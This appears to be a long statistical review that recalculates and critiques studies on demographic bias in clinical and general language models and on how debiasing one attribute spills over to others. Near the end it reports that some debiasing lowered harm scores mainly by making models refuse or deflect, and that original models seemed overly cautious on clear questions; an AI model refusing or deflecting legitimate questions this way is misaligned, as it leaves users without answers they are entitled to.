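After fine-tuning, the remaining gaps from the reference were 5.48 points for Arab patients and 2.44 points for Black patients. Benkirane and colleagues describe these gaps as changes, an improvement for Arab patients and a decrease for Black patients. The result for Black patients actually changed by 4.92 points, from 2.48 above the reference to 2.44 below it.

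The preprint does not give the model's overall accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so we cannot tell even from the changes whether the model got better or worse for anyone. Accuracy for Black patients rose by about 1 point if accuracy on the cases with no stated ethnicity rose by 6 points, but fell by about 5 points if accuracy on those cases stayed the same.

### Recalculating the gender gap

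The figures labelled "equality of odds" match accuracy ranges. For ethnicity, the difference between the highest and lowest gaps is 5.95 percentage points before training and 7.92 after, which round to the published 0.06 and 0.08.

For gender, the published figures match only if the range leaves out the neutral versions.

| Accuracy range for gender | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 1.56 | 1.00 |
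| Female, male and neutral | 2.49 | 3.49 |

The study's other experiments include the neutral versions in the same measure. In the prompting experiment, for example, GPT-4o was right on 62.88% of male versions, 61.96% of female ones and 60.85% of neutral ones. The reported figure, 2.03, is the male accuracy minus the neutral accuracy. With neutral versions included, the gender figure after fine-tuning would have risen from 0.02 to 0.03, and the study would have reported wider gaps for both attributes.

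The researchers write that performance became more balanced "relative to the neutral case", but their own figures contradict this. Before training, the model was more accurate on versions that stated a gender than on neutral ones, by 2.49 points for female versions and 0.93 for male versions. After training, it was less accurate on them, by 2.49 points for female versions and 3.49 for male versions. There is a reasonable case for comparing only men and women, since medical records nearly always state a patient's sex, but the researchers' claim is about the neutral versions too.

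### Recalculating the ethnicity gaps

The ethnicity gaps differ from one another by multiples of about 0.495 points, which is how much one answer counts in a group of 202. The full test set has about 285 versions for each ethnicity, so the table seems to cover only about 70% of them.

On this basis, the model got about 12 more answers right for Black patients than for White patients before fine-tuning, and about 8 fewer afterwards. The range across the five ethnicities grew from 12 answers to 16.

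The five published gaps share one reference group, which is probably small because each case has three versions for every ethnicity but only one original. If the model happened to do unusually well or badly on the originals, all five gaps would shift together. There is some sign of this, since the five ethnicities averaged 1.4 points below the reference before training and 1.9 points above it afterwards. Comparing the ethnicities with one another avoids the problem.

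| Accuracy compared with the average of the other four ethnicities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| Asian | −2.6 | +0.7 |
| Black | +4.8 | −5.4 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| White | −2.6 | −0.5 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between Black patients and the others was about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. The published range rose from 0.06 to 0.08, which suggests a modest widening but doesn't show the reversal, because the range doesn't depend on the order of the groups. Asian, Hispanic and White patients started within 2 points of one another and ended within 1.

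Skew size adds little to this. The gender score improved under both interpretations of the measure. The ethnicity score improved under the original convention but worsened slightly under the researchers' rule that zero is best, with its distance from zero rising from 0.49 to 0.60.

The preprint also does not specify which classes it used to calculate skew size. If they were the four answer letters, chance could explain much of the change of 1.09. The skewness of four values drawn at random from a normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.59, so the skewness of two unrelated sets would typically differ by about 0.8, which is not much smaller than the change.

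### Testing paired answers

The researchers report no significance tests or margins of error. They set the model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the random variation between runs of the same prompt. Chance can still affect the results because the 96 cases are a small sample of those a doctor might see, and because a model may change its answer after any change of wording, even one unrelated to the patient.

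Because every group gets the same cases, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test is the standard choice when each answer is either right or wrong. For Black and White patients, it works as follows:

1. Match each Black version with the White version of the same case and gender.
2. Discard the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, because they contain no information about the gap.
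3. Count the pairs in which only the Black version was right (b) and those in which only the White version was right (c).
4. If ethnicity has no effect, each remaining pair is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Calculate how often a split at least as uneven as b to c would then occur.

The preprint gives the difference between b and c but not their sum. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) provides a basis for a rough estimate. It changed the patient's gender in 919 cases from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. If 15% of the 202 pairs differ, the sum of b and c is about 30.

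The 12-answer advantage for Black patients before fine-tuning would then be a split of 21 to 9. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The 8-answer disadvantage after fine-tuning would be a split of 11 to 19, and a split at least that uneven happens about 20% of the time. With five ethnicities there are ten pairs to compare, so a result needs a probability below about 0.5% to be convincing on its own. The largest gap in the data, 16 answers between Arab and Black patients after fine-tuning, would be a split of 23 to 7, which has a probability of almost exactly 0.5%.

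The 15% figure is only a guess for this experiment. It may be too high, because Yang and colleagues included changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't count in McNemar's test. It may be too low, because the JAMA cases are harder and a small model may be less consistent.

### Clustered versions

McNemar's test assumes the 202 pairs are independent, but they aren't. They probably come from about 67 cases with three gender versions each. If the word "Black" changes the model's answer in the male version of a case, it will often change it in the female version too.

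The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of versions per case and r is the correlation between them. With three versions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles, so 202 pairs provide only as much information as 101 independent pairs. The 23-to-7 split would then no longer be close to convincing.

An analyst with access to the individual answers could use a cluster bootstrap instead of guessing the correlation. The analyst would draw 96 cases at random from the 96 in the test set, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each case together, then recalculate every gap before and after training. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of results, which is the margin of error.

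The published figures allow only a rough version of this. The standard error of a gap between two groups is approximately

√(share of pairs that differ / number of pairs) = √(0.15 / 202) = 2.7 points

The next table applies this to the changes caused by fine-tuning, assuming that the errors before and after training are independent and that there are about 337 pairs for gender. The last column uses a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same case.

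| Change after fine-tuning | Points | 95% margin, versions independent | 95% margin, versions correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | −0.6 | ±5.8 | ±10.1 |
| Female minus neutral | −5.0 | ±5.8 | ±10.1 |
| Male minus neutral | −4.4 | ±5.8 | ±10.1 |
| Arab minus no ethnicity | +6.5 | at least ±7.6 | at least ±10.7 |
| Black minus no ethnicity | −4.9 | at least ±7.6 | at least ±10.7 |
| Black minus the other four ethnicities | −10.3 | ±6.0 | ±8.4 |

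The reported narrowing of the gender gap is about a tenth of its margin of error, so it isn't evidence that fine-tuning helped. The changes relative to the neutral versions, which are in the opposite direction, are also within their margins of error.

The widening of the ethnicity range is equally uncertain. Under the same assumptions, if the model treated all five ethnicities equally, chance alone would still produce a range of about 4.5 points, or 6.3 points if versions of the same case are correlated. The range before training was 5.95 points, so even the original model's ethnicity gap may have been mostly noise.

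The reversal for Black patients is the only change that exceeds both margins, and it deserves to be taken more seriously than the study's headline results, but it is not firmly established. It stands out only after looking at all five groups, and allowing for that raises the margins to about 7.9 and 11.1 points. The change of 10.3 points exceeds only the first. Even if the effect is real in this training run, it might not appear in another.

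### How large a test would need to be

For a paired test, the number of pairs needed is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs that differ / gap²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. If 15% of pairs differ, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,900 independent pairs. If only 10% differ, it requires about 2,000. Without pairing, comparing two separate sets of patients at 60% accuracy would require about 9,400 cases in each group.

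Adding versions of each case helps less than adding new cases. With three versions per case and a correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 2,000 original cases, but the JAMA collection has only 1,734. Showing that fine-tuning changed a gap by 2 points would take roughly twice as many cases, because the old and new gaps are both uncertain.

With 202 pairs, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7.6 points. A sample of this size would usually reveal a disparity that severe, but it is too small to show whether a 2-point gap had been halved.

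Measuring the probabilities the model assigns to its answers would get more information from a small test set. If changing the patient's ethnicity lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still gives the same answer, so McNemar's test misses the change. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that counts of changed answers almost always missed. These measures can be used only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities.

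### Comparing demographic changes with paraphrases

A statistically significant gap may still reflect sensitivity to wording. When Yang and colleagues reworded one sentence of each MedQA case without changing the patient's gender, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers, almost as many as when they changed the gender. In one of their tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases altered more of the text. They recommend comparing every demographic change with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text.

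In the clinical study, changing a patient's gender means replacing pronouns throughout the case, whereas adding an ethnicity may take a single word. The gender versions could therefore differ more from one another than the ethnicity versions do, simply because more of the text has changed.

Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models, using paraphrases as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those concerned gender. The method can detect strong effects. When they asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers. But the medical test had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the medical meaning, which makes the baseline too demanding. The lack of significant results for gender means that any effect it had was too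 small to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

Counting changed answers can also miss a small bias that is always in the same direction. In a test with short biographies, swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's choice between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But rewriting a biography to describe a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5. A repeat of the clinical experiment would therefore need a paraphrase baseline and a test of whether the model's preferences shift consistently in one direction.

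### The explanation model

The results for explanations look much more dramatic. Benkirane and colleagues used a separate language model to turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They compared 100 sentences with gender-swapped copies to find the direction in which embeddings move when a sentence becomes more feminine. Their bias score adds up how far each word of an explanation points in that direction, weighted by the word's importance. Positive scores are feminine and negative ones masculine.

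For female patients, the "median bias score", which is actually an average, fell from 3.02 to 0.13. For male patients, it moved from about −1.6 to about −0.4, averaged over the five ethnicities. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank by almost 90%. The gap also shrank on a simpler measure based on the embedding of the whole explanation, where the score went from 0.24 to −0.08 for women and from −0.18 to −0.13 for men.

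These changes are too large to dismiss as noise, but it is less clear that they reflect reduced bias. The score responds to words that merely identify the patient. In the researchers' examples, "she is sick" scores 0.22, "he is sick" −0.14 and "they are sick" 0.00, though none of these sentences contains a stereotype. JAMA's discussions often explain a disease or a test in general terms. A model trained to imitate them may have learned to write "she" and "he" less often, which would bring both scores closer to zero.

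The length of the explanations could have a similar effect. The bias score is a sum over words, so a shorter explanation tends to score closer to zero even if its wording is equally slanted. Removing explicitly gendered words and dividing the score by the number of words would show how much of the improvement remains.

The task also limits what the result could mean in practice. The explanation model receives the correct solution before it writes, so the test measures how the model justifies an answer rather than how it reaches one. Because the answer model and the explanation model are separate, the study does not show that one round of fine-tuning improved explanations while making answers less equal.

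The scores also varied by medical speciality.

| Speciality | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 0.88 | −1.83 | −2.71 |
| Psychiatry | 0.97 | −0.56 | −1.53 |
| Ophthalmology | 1.38 | 0.33 | −1.05 |
| General medicine | 0.49 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| Cardiology | −1.24 | −1.94 | −0.70 |
| Dermatology | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| Neurosurgery | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.11 |

All seven scores moved in the masculine direction. This helped in dermatology, which started out feminine, but made cardiology even more masculine. The average distance from zero fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.83. The whole-text measure also became more masculine for every ethnic group, by between 0.07 for Arab patients and 0.15 for Black patients.

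Benkirane and colleagues conclude that correcting gender bias may require a different approach for each speciality. But if the 96 test cases cover these seven fields, each field has fewer than 14 cases on average, and one unusual disease could change a score considerably. The evidence is stronger for the consistent shift across all seven fields than for the differences between them, and that shift looks more like a general change in writing style.

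### Prompting and the smaller experiments

The researchers also tried to reduce bias with prompts. Eight models answered up to 2,200 versions of 140 cases using three prompts: a plain question, one with an added instruction to avoid bias and gender stereotyping, and a longer one that also asked the model to examine its own assumptions first.

The range across male, female and neutral accuracy averaged 1.62 points over the eight models with the plain question, 1.46 with the instruction and 1.59 with the longer prompt. The instruction narrowed the range for four models and widened it for four, while the longer prompt narrowed it for three and widened it for five. Random variation would produce a similar pattern, so the experiment provides no evidence that either prompt made accuracy more equal.

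Prompting sometimes changed accuracy for every group. The instruction to avoid bias lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 points for men, 3.9 for women, and 2.1 to 4.3 depending on ethnicity. The longer prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3 points for men and neutral patients and about 2 for women.

An earlier part of the study compared cases that varied only in gender with cases that varied in both gender and ethnicity. GPT-3.5's gap between male and neutral versions was 0.00 points in the first set and 3.77 in the second, and Benkirane and colleagues attribute such changes to adding ethnicity. However, the first set has 200 cases from oncology, psychiatry and surgery, while the second has 72 from oncology and paediatrics. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy was 42.3% on one and 50.1% on the other, so the different cases could explain the larger gap.

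The second set also allows a comparison of intersectional groups, such as Black women. The gap between the best and worst of the nine groups was 5.56 points for all three models tested. With 72 answers per group, that is a difference of four answers, which could easily arise by chance.

In a final test, the models answered without seeing the four options. GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the correct label about 20% of the time, and its match rates for the five ethnicities were within 1 percentage point of one another. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched 6% to 8% of the time. Exact matching counts a correct diagnosis in different words as wrong, so these figures understate the models' diagnostic accuracy.

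### Later studies

No published study appears to have repeated the fine-tuning experiment on a newer model. Later clinical work has focused on measurement. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), which cites the experiment, keeps each case's critical symptoms fixed and varies the patient's pronouns among "he", "she" and a non-binary form to test whether a model's reasoning stays stable.

The pain study by Young and Matthews comes closer to the testing that the fine-tuning experiment lacked. They compared each patient identity with a White male reference on the same case, using the same random seed, and covered 24 model configurations in the second part of the study. Some configurations were the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which isolates the effect of that setting. They did not fine-tune any models, so their results do not show whether training on counterfactual versions would narrow or reverse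 a gap.

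## Why correcting one attribute can change another

Suppose a model answers equally many cases about four groups of patients, and further training improves only its answers about white women.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 70% | 70% |
| Black men | 80% | 80% |
| White women | 75% | 85% |
| White men | 75% | 75% |
| All women | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| All men | 77.5% | 77.5% |
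| All Black patients | 75% | 75% |
| All white patients | 75% | 80% |

Spillover is a change in disparity on one attribute caused by training aimed at another. It may mean that the model is now less accurate for some people, or only that some people gained more than others. For example, a gender gap can fall from 5 points to zero while a 5-point ethnicity gap opens, even though the model does no worse for anyone. The ethnicity gap could be the same size if accuracy had fallen for one group, so a study needs to report each group's accuracy before and after training. The clinical fine-tuning experiment reported only gaps, so either explanation is possible there.

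How much the ethnicity gap changes depends on which women's results improve. To close the gender gap without changing the results for men, the gains for Black women and white women must add up to 10 points. The ethnicity gap then changes by half the difference between the two gains.

| Gain for Black women | Gain for white women | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 points in favour of white patients |
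| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 points in favour of Black patients |

All three outcomes are equally good under a penalty that covers only the gender gap, so we should expect spillover whenever something makes the gains uneven.

### Intersectional groups

An intersectional group, such as Black women, is defined by two or more attributes. Suppose a 5-point gain raises Black women from 70% to 75% and white women from 75% to 80%, while white men are at 75% and Black men at 80%. Women, men, Black patients and white patients then all average 77.5%, so comparing one attribute at a time shows no gap, even though half the patients belong to groups that are 5 points behind.

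Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that a model can meet a fairness condition for each attribute separately and still fail it for combinations of attributes, a problem they called "fairness gerrymandering" (cited in Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*). For example, a model could be right 90% of the time for Black women and white men but only 60% of the time for Black men and white women. If the four groups were the same size, its accuracy would still be 75% for each gender and each ethnicity.

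Chen and colleagues measure intersectional fairness by comparing the best-served and worst-served intersectional groups. In the opening example, the accuracy gap between these groups grows from 10 points to 15 when accuracy improves for white women. The training closes the gender gap but does not change accuracy for Black women, who already had the lowest.

### Rebalancing the training data

The uneven gains can start in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 40 Black men, 40 white men, 2 Black women and 18 white women, so 58% of the people are white. A developer balances gender by including every woman four times. The set now has 80 examples of men and 80 of women, but 70% of the examples are of white people, because most of the women were white.

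Chen and colleagues give this explanation for the results of Fair-SMOTE, a method that balances a dataset by adding synthetic examples. Fair-SMOTE was one of 11 fairness methods they tested on conventional classifiers, which are small models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from a table of facts about each person. Two of their five datasets cover healthcare use, and the other three cover income, reoffending and credit default. Each records sex and either race or age.

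The researchers applied each method to one attribute and measured fairness on the other. They tested each method in 120 scenarios, which combined ten such tasks, four types of classifier and three fairness measures, and averaged each scenario over 20 runs. Fairness on the ignored attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios on average.

That figure counts any decline, however small, so a method with no systematic effect on the ignored attribute would still make it worse about half the time. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant decline is more informative. It averaged 29.1% but varied greatly between methods, as these six show.

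| Method | How it works | Ignored attribute worse | Large, significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples to balance groups and outcomes | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain predictions according to group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Builds a fairness goal into training | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Reweighting | Changes how much each example counts | 49.2% | 2.5% |
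| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Changes some predictions at random | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Five of the 11 methods produced about nine-tenths of the large declines, so spillover in these classifiers came mostly from particular methods and was not an unavoidable result of correcting one attribute.

The table also suggests that rebalancing alone is not enough to cause serious harm, since reweighting rebalances the training data too but almost never caused a large decline. Fair-SMOTE alters the data much more. It equalises the outcomes as well as the groups, even though only 17% to 24% of examples have the favourable outcome in four of the five datasets. It also removes examples that it classifies as ambiguous.

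Reject option classification causes spillover in another way. When the classifier is unsure about someone, the method decides in their favour if they belong to the disadvantaged group and against them if they belong to the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues argue that if the method targets sex, many of the uncertain cases will be white women and non-white men, because each of these groups has one advantage and one disadvantage. The method then approves more white women and rejects more non-white men, which helps women overall but widens the gap between races.

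### Correlated attributes

Spillover can occur even if women in every ethnic group benefit equally. Suppose 80% of the Black patients in a test are women, but only 50% of the white patients are. Raising accuracy by 10 points for women in both groups raises it by 8 points for Black patients overall and by 5 points for white patients. The ethnicity gap then narrows by 3 points if Black patients were behind, or widens by 3 points if they were ahead.

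Correcting one attribute should therefore tend to improve fairness on another when the same people are disadvantaged on both. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the correlation between the two attributes in each dataset with how often fairness on the ignored attribute got worse.

| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Ignored attribute worse (two tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.101 | 44.7%, 56.8% |
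| Reoffending | 0.068 | 40.9%, 33.3% |
| Healthcare use, first dataset | −0.015 | 74.2%, 64.4% |
| Healthcare use, second dataset | −0.016 | 48.5%, 51.5% |
| Credit default | −0.069 | 84.1%, 76.5% |

The trend is in the expected direction, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the ten tasks, reported as statistically significant. But the two tasks in each dataset share the same correlation between attributes, so there are effectively only five data points. Averaging the two tasks in each dataset gives a rank correlation of −0.5, which could easily arise by chance with five points. The attributes are also almost unrelated in all five datasets, and the two healthcare datasets have nearly identical correlations between attributes but quite different results.

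Some support comes from healthcare, where Dang and colleagues compared methods that adjust classifiers' predictions. They found that the side effects on other attributes depended on the method and, most of all, on how the attributes were correlated.

In a counterfactual test, every case appears with every combination of gender and ethnicity, so these attributes are not correlated in the test data. Attributes can still be correlated in the text on which the language model was originally trained. If that text often mentions a religion together with a particular ethnicity or role for women, the model may learn to represent the religion and that ethnicity or role in similar ways.

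### Shared internal representations

Researchers can estimate a gender direction in a language model's activations by comparing phrases such as "he is" and "she is", and can find a direction for ethnicity in the same way. If the two directions are at right angles, removing one doesn't affect the other. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, a text whose activation lies one unit along the gender direction also has a component of 0.3 along the ethnicity direction, and removing the gender component removes that 0.3 as well.

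Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to this kind of overlap. They tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each target they used four techniques, making 160 interventions in total:

- Logit steering removes the target's direction from the activations of one layer, or processing stage, near the end of the model.
- Activation patching does the same in the last five layers.
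- BiasEdit trains small networks to calculate a change to the weights of one layer.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the target bias.

None of these is ordinary fine-tuning, although BiasEdit does change the model's weights. The results are evidence that spillover can happen in language models, but we can't tell from them how often fine-tuning causes it.

The researchers tested every modified model with StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations each. One context introduces a Hispanic neighbour. The stereotyped continuation is that he can't speak English, the anti-stereotyped one is that he went to college and teaches, and the unrelated one is about dogs' tails. StereoSet uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the continuations to calculate two scores:

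- The coherence score is the percentage of contexts for which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The best score is 100.
- The stereotype score is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one. The best score is 50.

A combined score rewards both:

combined score = coherence score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

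Only 33 of the 160 interventions (20.6%) significantly improved the combined score for the bias they targeted. Each intervention also had three tests on biases it did not target, and the combined score fell significantly in 151 of those 480 tests (31.5%).

A model's combined score can fall even when the model becomes less stereotyped, so the 31.5% doesn't mean that bias increased in almost a third of the tests. For example, a model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 72. If an intervention lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers the coherence score to 75, the combined score falls to 67.5. In a plot of stereotype scores alone, many interventions reduced the target bias and increased another, but Chand and colleagues don't say how many.

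Some of the damage seems to come from the interventions making the models worse at handling sentences about professions, whichever bias they targeted. Interventions against race bias lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points on average, and interventions against profession bias lowered it by 3.16. We would expect these drops to differ more if overlap between race and profession were the main cause.

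Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Logit steering lowered the target's stereotype score in 35% of runs, activation patching in 42.5%, prompting in 45% and BiasEdit in 72.5%. A technique that rarely reduces the target bias provides weak evidence about how successful debiasing affects other biases.

Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest declines when it was not the target. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion together with race and gender, because writing about religion often involves both. They also offer a simpler explanation. StereoSet has only 78 examples about religion, compared with 976 about race, so one changed preference moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points.

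Shared representations are still a plausible cause, but the experiment did not measure the angles between the attributes' directions. A more direct test would check whether correcting one attribute most affects the attributes whose directions overlap most with its own.

### A changed tendency to answer "unknown"

Fine-tuning on questions about gender may also teach a model when to give a definite answer, which can affect its answers on any topic. The clearest evidence comes from BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes that Taraghi and colleagues used.

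Half of the questions are ambiguous, like the one about the boy and girl after a maths class, so the correct answer is "unknown". The other half are clear. In one of these, the model must say which of two preschool teachers is bad. The woman has many negative reviews and the man has more experience, so the correct answer is the woman. A model that always answers "unknown" gets every ambiguous question right and every clear one wrong.

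In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected responses, to reduce gender bias in three models. They turned each of 3,847 gender questions into two training pairs, with the correct answer as the preferred response and a different wrong answer as the rejected response in each pair. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on nine more attributes, including transgender identity.

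On the ambiguous and clear questions combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The average gain was 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results are more mixed when the two types of question are scored separately. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy on ambiguous questions, then on clear ones, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
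|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (the target) | +10.8 / +29.6 | +19.8 / +10.6 | +0.6 / +8.1 |
| Transgender identity | +4.4 / +23.4 | +3.9 / +19.0 | +0.7 / +3.2 |
| Age | +1.9 / +23.6 | +6.4 / +9.7 | +8.4 / +3.3 |
| Disability | +2.2 / +26.7 | −4.0 / +9.1 | +4.2 / +4.9 |
| Nationality | +4.2 / +20.0 | +3.3 / +4.4 | +3.1 / +2.4 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 / +25.1 | −14.3 / +20.3 | −2.4 / +8.8 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 / +25.5 | +11.6 / +3.5 | +1.5 / +1.3 |
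| Religion | +0.9 / +23.5 | +2.4 / +17.2 | +2.8 / +7.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | +0.9 / +26.4 | −0.8 / +8.2 | +1.2 / +6.6 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.2 / +33.2 | −5.6 / +12.6 | −0.2 / +7.4 |

Two of the ambiguous figures for Qwen differ from the published ones, which are +13.7 for transgender identity and −2.1 for sexual orientation. The published starting accuracies for these attributes appear to be misprints because they conflict with the model's overall results, so the table uses starting values that match those results.

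Training against gender bias helped with other attributes more often than it harmed them, although Paraschou and colleagues emphasise the losses on ambiguous questions. Of the 27 results for untargeted attributes on these questions, 14 were statistically significant gains and five were significant losses. The significant losses were for physical appearance in all three models, and for disability and sexual orientation in Llama. Results for ethnicity improved in every model, on both ambiguous and clear questions.

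After fine-tuning, both models seem to have become more likely to name someone when answering questions about physical appearance. Llama's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on ambiguous questions, where naming someone is always wrong, and rose from 68.0% to 88.2% on clear questions, where the correct answer names someone. Mistral's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.8% on ambiguous questions and rose from 47.3% to 72.5% on clear ones. Paraschou and colleagues suggest that the original models were too cautious about sensitive subjects, which would explain their low accuracy on clear questions.

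This can't be the whole explanation, because naming someone more often would lower accuracy on all ambiguous questions. On gender and ethnicity, the models improved on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so they must also have become better at recognising whether a question contained enough information. It is unknown why they did not learn this for physical appearance.

It is also unclear whether the models became more stereotyped about appearance, because the study reports only accuracy. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 88 of 100 ambiguous questions, names the stereotyped person in 10 and names the other person in 2. After training, it answers "unknown" to 78 and names each person in 11. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points, but the preference for the stereotyped person has disappeared. BBQ's bias score would show this change, because it subtracts the number of anti-stereotyped answers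 from the number of stereotyped ones and divides the result by the number of all answers.

Part of Mistral's decline comes from how the researchers counted answers. Before training, Mistral gave no valid answer to 31 of the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance, and the published accuracy excludes these questions. Counting them as wrong reduces the decline from 11.0 points to 7.6.

The experiment also has no control model trained on preference pairs unrelated to gender, so some of the losses that Paraschou and colleagues attribute to gender training may come from fine-tuning in general. Taraghi and colleagues found large losses on ambiguous questions after fine-tuning models mostly on general conversations.

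### Evidence of beneficial transfer

Training on gender alone can reduce bias on attributes the training never mentioned. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) used DPO to teach models to prefer StereoSet's anti-stereotyped continuations. Training on gender examples alone worked about as well across BBQ's nine categories as training on examples about gender, race, religion and profession together. The gender set had 993 examples and the combined set had 8,497, so the amount of data can't explain this success.

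They measured the results with a "Bias-Free Score", the share of ambiguous BBQ questions that a model answers with either "unknown" or the anti-stereotyped person. Under the prompt, the model must choose one of the two people, and "unknown" is not listed as an option.

Xu and colleagues break the answers down by type only for models trained on all four kinds of bias. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

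| Model | "Unknown" | Anti-stereotyped person | Stereotyped person | Stereotyped share when naming someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 24.6% | 27.8% | 47.6% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after DPO | 37.3% | 21.3% | 41.4% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 70.1% | 11.1% | 18.8% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, after DPO | 78.2% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B chat, before | 17.8% | 36.1% | 46.1% | 56% |
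| DeepSeek 7B chat, after DPO | 28.6% | 32.1% | 39.2% | 55% |

The models improved because they answered "unknown" more often. When they named someone, they chose the stereotyped person about as often as before. This could explain why the benefit extends to untrained attributes, since a model doesn't need to learn anything about age or religion to name someone less often. The benefit is real for ambiguous questions, but the researchers left out BBQ's clear questions, so the score doesn't measure whether the models also became less likely to give answers that the text supported. Not every model improved, and Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.4%.

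In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a procedure that works for any attribute. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines a person who contradicts it, and describes that person in detail. Training Llama 3.1 8B on gender examples reduced its bias on other attributes by up to 14.8%. On average, each of the five techniques improved results on untrained attributes.

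Fine-tuning may not account for much of this. In their main experiment, with training examples about nine attributes, Raj and colleagues compared three fine-tuned models with the originals on six measures of bias. Of the 18 comparisons, 15 were inconclusive, two showed an improvement and one showed a decline. Asking an original model to revise its own answer with one of the techniques reduced bias much more. On WinoBias, a test of stereotypes about occupations, revision reduced Llama 3.1 8B's bias by 15.7 points, while training alone reduced it by 1.5, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The basic revision instructions don't mention any particular attribute, so it is unsurprising that they help with many.

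The largest reductions in harm scores can also come from models avoiding the question. In a test with 50 open-ended prompts, combining training and revision lowered the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6, but raised the score for refusing or deflecting from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Training alone left refusals unchanged but lowered the harm score only to 0.76.

### Why the findings disagree

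Paraschou and colleagues found harm on ambiguous questions, while Xu and colleagues, who used only ambiguous questions, found benefits. The difference between ambiguous and clear questions therefore can't explain why their results differ.

The choice of measure explains part of the effect. Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the anti-stereotyped responses. Its share of "unknown" answers fell from 24.6% to 12.8%, while its share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 27.8% to 39.4%. Paraschou and colleagues count only "unknown" as correct, so by their standard the model lost almost 12 points. The Bias-Free Score treats both kinds of answer as equally good, so it hardly changed, from 52.4% to 52.1%.

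The better standard depends on the use. If a hospital asks a model which of two patients is exaggerating their pain, and the records don't show which, naming the patient who defies the stereotype is still an unfounded accusation, so counting only "unknown" as correct is safer. An anti-stereotyped answer does less damage in a creative task, where there may be no factually correct answer.

The measure can hide losses, but it can't explain the gains after DPO, which came from more "unknown" answers and would count as gains under either standard. Training methods and data probably matter more. With the same StereoSet material, supervised fine-tuning halved the rate at which Llama answered "unknown", while DPO raised it by half from its original level. The training pairs of Paraschou and colleagues also differed from StereoSet's. About half came from clear questions, where the preferred response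 names a person, so these pairs rewarded the models for naming someone when a text seemed to give a reason to.

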